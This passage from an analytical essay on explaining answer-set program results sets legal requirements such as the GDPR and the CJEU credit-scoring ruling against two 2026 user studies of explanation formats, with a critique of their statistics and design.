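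When a language model writes the rules, the conclusion is still certain to follow from the program. People can also inspect the rules, and a correction to a rule applies to every later case, whereas a language model may repeat a mistake after someone has pointed it out. But a person who wants to know why the program contains a rule, such as the one that derived a fever from a loss of appetite in the chickenpox example, can only ask the language model. Its answer is the sort of explanation that Tudor and colleagues distrust.

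### What the law asks for

Papers on explaining answer sets often cite European law as a motive. Fandinno and Schulz mention new regulation, and Arias and colleagues begin with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They say that "Art. 71" gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the wording comes from recital 71, which is part of the preamble (EUR-Lex). Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't create rights by themselves.

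The binding articles are narrower. Article 15 gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22 lets them contest a decision and ask for human intervention. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that only the recital explicitly mentions an explanation. For this reason, before the regulation took effect in 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed that it contains a right to explanation in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*.

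In February 2025, the EU's highest court read Article 15 more broadly. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

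The phrase "actually applied" seems to fit a record of the solver's search better than a later reconstruction. But if a logic program has only one answer set, the rules and the customer's data determine the result, so a reconstructed graph arguably describes the principles applied even if it doesn't describe the search. This argument fails if the program has several answer sets and the customer's contract depended on which one the solver found first.

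A justification tree also doesn't show the customer how different data would have affected the result. Why-not provenance and contrastive explanations come closer to doing so. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, so a company couldn't satisfy it by printing a complete s(CASP) proof.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" when certain high-risk systems are involved. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons. Official guidance, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), requires these to be factors the lender "actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out any principal reason. An s(CASP) proof gives only the first failed condition of each rule,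 so it could omit a reason that the lender must disclose.

### A user study with flowers, mushrooms and cacti

The Court wants the customer to understand the explanation, but researchers have rarely tested whether people understand explanations of answer sets. Arias and colleagues measured how long s(CASP) takes to print its explanations, but not what a doctor learns from them. Eiter and colleagues list whether non-experts can follow such explanations as an open problem. Two small studies from 2026 did ask readers, and there seem to be hardly any others.

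Saribatur and colleagues tested whether people learn more from an explanation if it leaves out irrelevant detail. They recruited paid participants on the online platform Prolific. Of the 157 people who started, 103 finished. The paper gives the final sample as 99, although the four groups add up to 97. Each group read a different version of the explanations that xclingo produces. The table illustrates the versions with the paper's simplest example, a flower that has a scent.

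| Group | People | Reasons given for the scent |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 19 | Spiky leaves; needs water, because it grows in water; head larger than its leaves |
| Clustering | 19 | Spiky leaves; needs water, because it grows in water or mud; head larger than its leaves |
| Removal | 15 | Needs water, because it grows in water; head larger than its leaves |
| Both | 44 | Needs water, because it grows in water or mud; head larger than its leaves |

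Clustering merges details that lead to the same result, here water and mud. Removal drops a detail that is the same in every case, here the spiky leaves. For both, the researchers simplified the program so that it still gave matching results for all the specimens in the study, then used xclingo to explain the simplified program.

Participants worked through flowers, mushrooms and cacti in random order. For each, they first saw two specimens that had a certain property, such as slow growth in cacti, with an explanation of why. They then decided, without explanations, whether each of six new specimens had the property. Three of the six did. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 or chose "I don't know".

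| Measure | Overall effect of the version | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 | Clustering beat the full explanation (p = 0.009), and so did both together (p = 0.016) |
| Answer time | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 | Both together were faster than the full explanation (p = 0.018) and than clustering alone (p = 0.017) |
| Confidence | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 | None |
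| Perceived usefulness | No difference | None |

The paper reports no standardised effect sizes, so the ones here are estimated from its test values. The version of the explanation accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. The difference between clustering and the full explanation is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, though with 19 people in each group the true value could be much smaller. The accuracy results are also fragile because their p-values appear to be uncorrected for the pairwise comparisons among four groups. Under a Bonferroni correction, which would require p < 0.0083, neither difference would be significant.

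According to the paper's abstract, removal reduces effort, but the results are less clear. The group given removal alone wasn't significantly faster than the group given full explanations. However, the removal-only group had just 15 members, and participants given both removal and clustering were faster than those given clustering alone, which suggests that removal saves time. Removal alone didn't improve accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that the full explanations may already have been simple enough, or that participants may not have realised why a shared feature was missing. For example, a description of a Siamese cat by its eye colour doesn't mention whiskers, because all cats have them.

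Participants were more confident when they were right (80 on average) than when they were wrong (69). But those who learned more from their explanations weren't significantly more confident and didn't rate the explanations as more useful, so a survey of opinions alone would have missed the benefit.

Participants had more trouble with negative cases, correctly classifying 70% of the specimens that lacked the property and 82% of those that had it, where guessing would give 50%. None of the simplifications changed this gap. Saribatur and colleagues cite a 1968 finding that people have more trouble with negative cases when a category requires several features at once. All the explanations in the study were for specimens that had the property, so it remains open whether explaining a negative conclusion would have helped. xclingo couldn't have provided such an explanation based on default negation.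 The researchers had to use classical negation even for the condition that a slow-growing cactus has no leaf-like shape, deriving it from the shape the cactus did have.

The study compares versions of an explanation but has no group without one, so it can't show how much any version helped. Its test cases also favoured the simplified versions. The researchers had decided which details were irrelevant by looking at all the specimens, including those in the test, so a removed detail could never decide an answer. It can for a new specimen. A reader of the shortened explanation for the flower would expect a flower with smooth leaves and a large head that grows in water to have a scent, but the original program requires spiky leaves. The shortened explanation is a valid argument from a different program, which agrees with the original only on the chosen cases.

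### Twelve readers of a nurse schedule

The other study, in Merhout and Inclezan's *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), surveyed 12 people. Their program schedules nurses for a month under 20 policies, mostly about the nurses' preferences, with a penalty for each violation. To explain why Zelda has 3 February off, the program forbids that day off, solves the problem again and reports which policies the new schedule violates. In this case, the new schedule would violate Zelda's preference for the first of her two weekly days off to fall on a Saturday.

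The survey asked for opinions on two explanations, the one about Zelda and one about why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. It had no comparison group and tested no new decisions.

| Answer | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Makes sense after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| Doesn't make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Needs more information | 3 | 5 |

The explanation about Howard says that if he had that shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", for example by making Yanni work at night against her wishes. The solver hadn't proved this, because it couldn't finish the search. The program stopped it when five seconds had passed without a new schedule, and treated the latest one as the best. A note below the explanation says that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. Nine of the twelve readers still said that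 the explanation made sense, as many as for the explanation about Zelda.
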